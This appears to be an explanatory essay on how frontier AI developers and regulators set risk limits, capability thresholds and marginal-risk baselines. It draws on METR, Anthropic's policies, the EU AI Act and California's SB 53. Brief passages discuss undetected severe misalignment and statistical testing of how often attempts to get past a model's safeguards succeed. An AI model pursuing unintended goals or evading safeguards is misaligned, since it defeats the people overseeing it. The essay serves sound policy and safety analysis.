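A model can cross a capability threshold and still pose little risk, for instance if only a few closely watched employees can use it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what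 it expected from future models, and had said the day before that its newest released model was probably still below the threshold.

Developers have reason to prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities in-house. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent those people are and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates highly unreliable. A capability threshold also lets a company avoid saying what chance of mass death it would accept.

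AI models' abilities are also becoming harder to test. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like.

### Working back from a limit

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first set a limit on risk, then work out which AI abilities would push the risk above that limit, and use those as its capability thresholds. The company would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions.

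Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a deadly biological attack. Its analysts think five groups a year will try to use the model for this, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards. If s is the chance that a group with full use of the model then carries out an attack it could not otherwise have managed, the added risk is about

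5 × 0.01 × s

This stays within the limit as long as s is no more than 0.002, or 1 in 500. The company would try to identify the ability level at which a model gives that much help and set its capability threshold there. Without safeguards, s would have to be no more than 1 in 50,000, so a weaker model would reach the limit.

The method depends on a correct estimate of how many groups will try. If 50 try instead of five, the risk is ten times the limit, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

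Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in stating a limit. A company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may allow far more risk in one field than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to call an estimate acceptable after seeing it. But a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without settling them, and think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits.

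### Severity without probability

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent.

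Nine of the 12 developers scored below 10 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13. No developer stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and almost none described seeking outside advice on what it should be.

OpenAI came closer than most to setting a probability limit for AI catastrophe. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what chance of such harm it would accept. The British criterion for industrial accidents, extended proportionally to larger death tolls, would allow an accident that kills 1,000 or more people once in 100,000 years. OpenAI's definition is as compatible with that limit as with a limit of one such disaster every ten years.

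The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful developer with a brief policy would score badly. The evaluators work at SaferAI, which helped write the third-ranked policy, and they based the criteria largely on a framework that SaferAI staff had helped develop. These are reasons not to read much into the rankings, but they don't affect the finding about probability, which anyone can check by reading the policies.

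Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July still sets no probability limit for catastrophe. The company had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now says it can't make that promise alone, because if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic recommends industry-wide measures to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and promises to follow a similar standard itself if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

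The new policy also requires regular reports on the risk from Anthropic's models. When the company introduced these reports, it said they would "quantify risk". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it says that severe, pervasive misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Readers may take "very unlikely" to mean anything from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000.

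### Measuring risk against a rival

Some developers judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a baseline, such as what people can already do with a search engine or with other companies' models. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses in 2025 that let them take competitors' practices into account when judging their safeguards. In its clause, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

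This makes some sense. If anyone can already download a model and use it to learn how to make a weapon, a second company protects few people by withholding the same information.

The trouble is that the baseline moves. Suppose the models of 2023 created a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some catastrophe, and each new release raises the chance by a tenth of what it was just before. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. After 25 releases the chance has risen by a factor of

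1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8

to about 1 in 900 a year. Small risks add up in the same way when regulators check chemicals one at a time, but here each approval also loosens the standard for the next. Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across the whole industry.

A fixed baseline would avoid this. Anthropic uses something similar in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which compares what a team could do with a model's help to what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Measured that way, the 25th release in the example would show nearly an elevenfold increase.

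But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model, its policy still allows it to argue that the risk is relatively low given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on this argument while the industry's total risk is high, it must disclose this, compare itself with its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and an independent trust that appoints some of the directors must approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these reports assess overall risk as well as marginal risk. The rules make it harder to use the argument without disclosing it, but they don't limit the total risk.

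### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Those who sign agree to define levels of risk for each danger, mainly in terms of capabilities, though they may add probability estimates. They must justify why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and must not go ahead if it isn't. The EU's AI Office receives their safety policies, but each developer proposes what counts as acceptable.

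California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't put a number on the probability, which only has to be "material". Large developers must publish a safety policy and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. A company that published an exact limit would make its own violations easier to prove, so the law may encourage vague policies.

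The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed in September 2026 to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding" and says it leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord's independent auditors can check whether a company follows its procedures, but they need a stated limit to judge whether the remaining risk is too high.

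Anthropic's chief executive has since called for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles, which include risk assessments, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but not a maximum probability of catastrophe. Amodei objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. That is a fair objection to some forecasts, but not to a limit. Certifiers set a limit for aircraft makers because the makers can change the risk of a crash.

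### Who should choose the number

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the public's decision about which risks to accept. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

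Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers have reversed this. They say talk of an arms race with China and of speculative "existential" risks has become an excuse for putting AI into weapons and infrastructure without meeting the limits required of other systems. They also accuse the field of borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and making them meaningless. They reject average human performance as a standard for AI in these settings because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

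The charge about competition fits Anthropic's decision to stop promising an acceptable level of risk on its own. It fits Koessler and colleagues badly, since their concern about catastrophic risks is why they want regulators to set limits. Past limits were also set less democratically than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. British aviation regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion limit themselves, and the one-in-a-million cancer standard began with a statistician's arbitrary figure.

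Others doubt that a number would mean much yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts applies here too, because a regulator who demands a probability may get a precise figure without a sound basis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes unresolved problems at every stage of risk management and a lack of stable scientific consensus.

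Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of this difficulty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its 1986 safety goals despite doubts about its first big risk study, but used them as guides rather than legal limits on existing plants. Governments could do the same for AI now. A public goal would give auditors a benchmark for a company's estimate and would show when a company had relaxed its standards. Making the goal a condition of release would be premature, because developers could meet it by choosing convenient assumptions.

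### Making a limit testable

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes modelling, step by step, how AI could cause harm and estimating the probability of each step. Developers would build these risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom also work at SaferAI, point out that an AI model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is only one input to this calculation.

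They adapt methods that reactor analysts already use, such as fault trees and event trees, and add structured ways of collecting expert judgement. They also warn that existing estimates tend to overlook how the steps depend on each other. Suppose one group in ten that tries to misuse a model is skilled. A skilled group has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the safeguards and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of carrying out an attack. For the other groups, both chances are 1 in 1,000. On average, each step has a probability of about 0.011, and multiplying the two averages gives 1 in 8,400 per group. The correct figure is

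0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, more than eight times as high, because the groups that can defeat the safeguards are also the ones that can build the weapon.

Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including aviation, nuclear power and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees. In aviation, for example, no single failure may be catastrophic. AI developers can offer few comparable guarantees yet, because they don't fully understand the inner workings of the systems they train. Touzet's team therefore wants more research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

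Some steps are easier to test than the whole chain. A regulator could require that no more than 1 in 100 attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. About 300 independent attempts without a success would support the conclusion that the model meets this limit, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. None of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues examined set a figure like this. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, and real attackers keep looking for new ones.
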